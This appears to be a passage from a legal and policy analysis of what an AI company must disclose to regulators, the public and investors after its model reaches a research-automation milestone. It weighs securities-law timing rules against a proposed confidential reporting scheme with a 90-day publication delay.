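| Regulators | Include the milestone in its next state summary if its risk assessment does | Tell CAISI at once, in confidence | Lie about the model or its risks |
| The public | Publish only what its own framework promises | Announce the result or decline to comment | Deny it |
| Investors | Disclose it before selling shares, if it is material, and avoid half-truths in later filings | File a voluntary 8-K | Tell selected shareholders who have not agreed to secrecy |

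The company's lawyers would probably treat the milestone as material and stop employees who know about it from trading the company's shares. If the finance chief accidentally mentions it to an analyst at 3 p.m. on Tuesday and realises the mistake immediately, the company has until 3 p.m. on Wednesday to disclose it publicly. If a reporter calls on Thursday, the company can lawfully say "no comment" but cannot lawfully deny the milestone. Basic v. Levinson arose from a company's false denials of merger talks.

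If nothing leaks and the company sells no shares, it can keep quiet for several more weeks, until its first annual report, which is due by 31 March. If the model is already doing most of the research by then, repeating that AI "may eventually" do so could be a half-truth. The company would have to change the wording, but it might do so in one sentence near the back of a very long document.

Under ARI's confidential plan, the regulator would have a full report by Friday, 12 February. If the law then delayed publication for 90 days, the public would get the figures on 13 May, about six weeks after the annual report. The delay would not excuse the company for misleading investors in March, so it might have to reveal the milestone early or leave out statements that would be misleading without it. Congress could avoid the conflict by ending the delay whenever the company files a report with the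 SEC or offers shares for sale.
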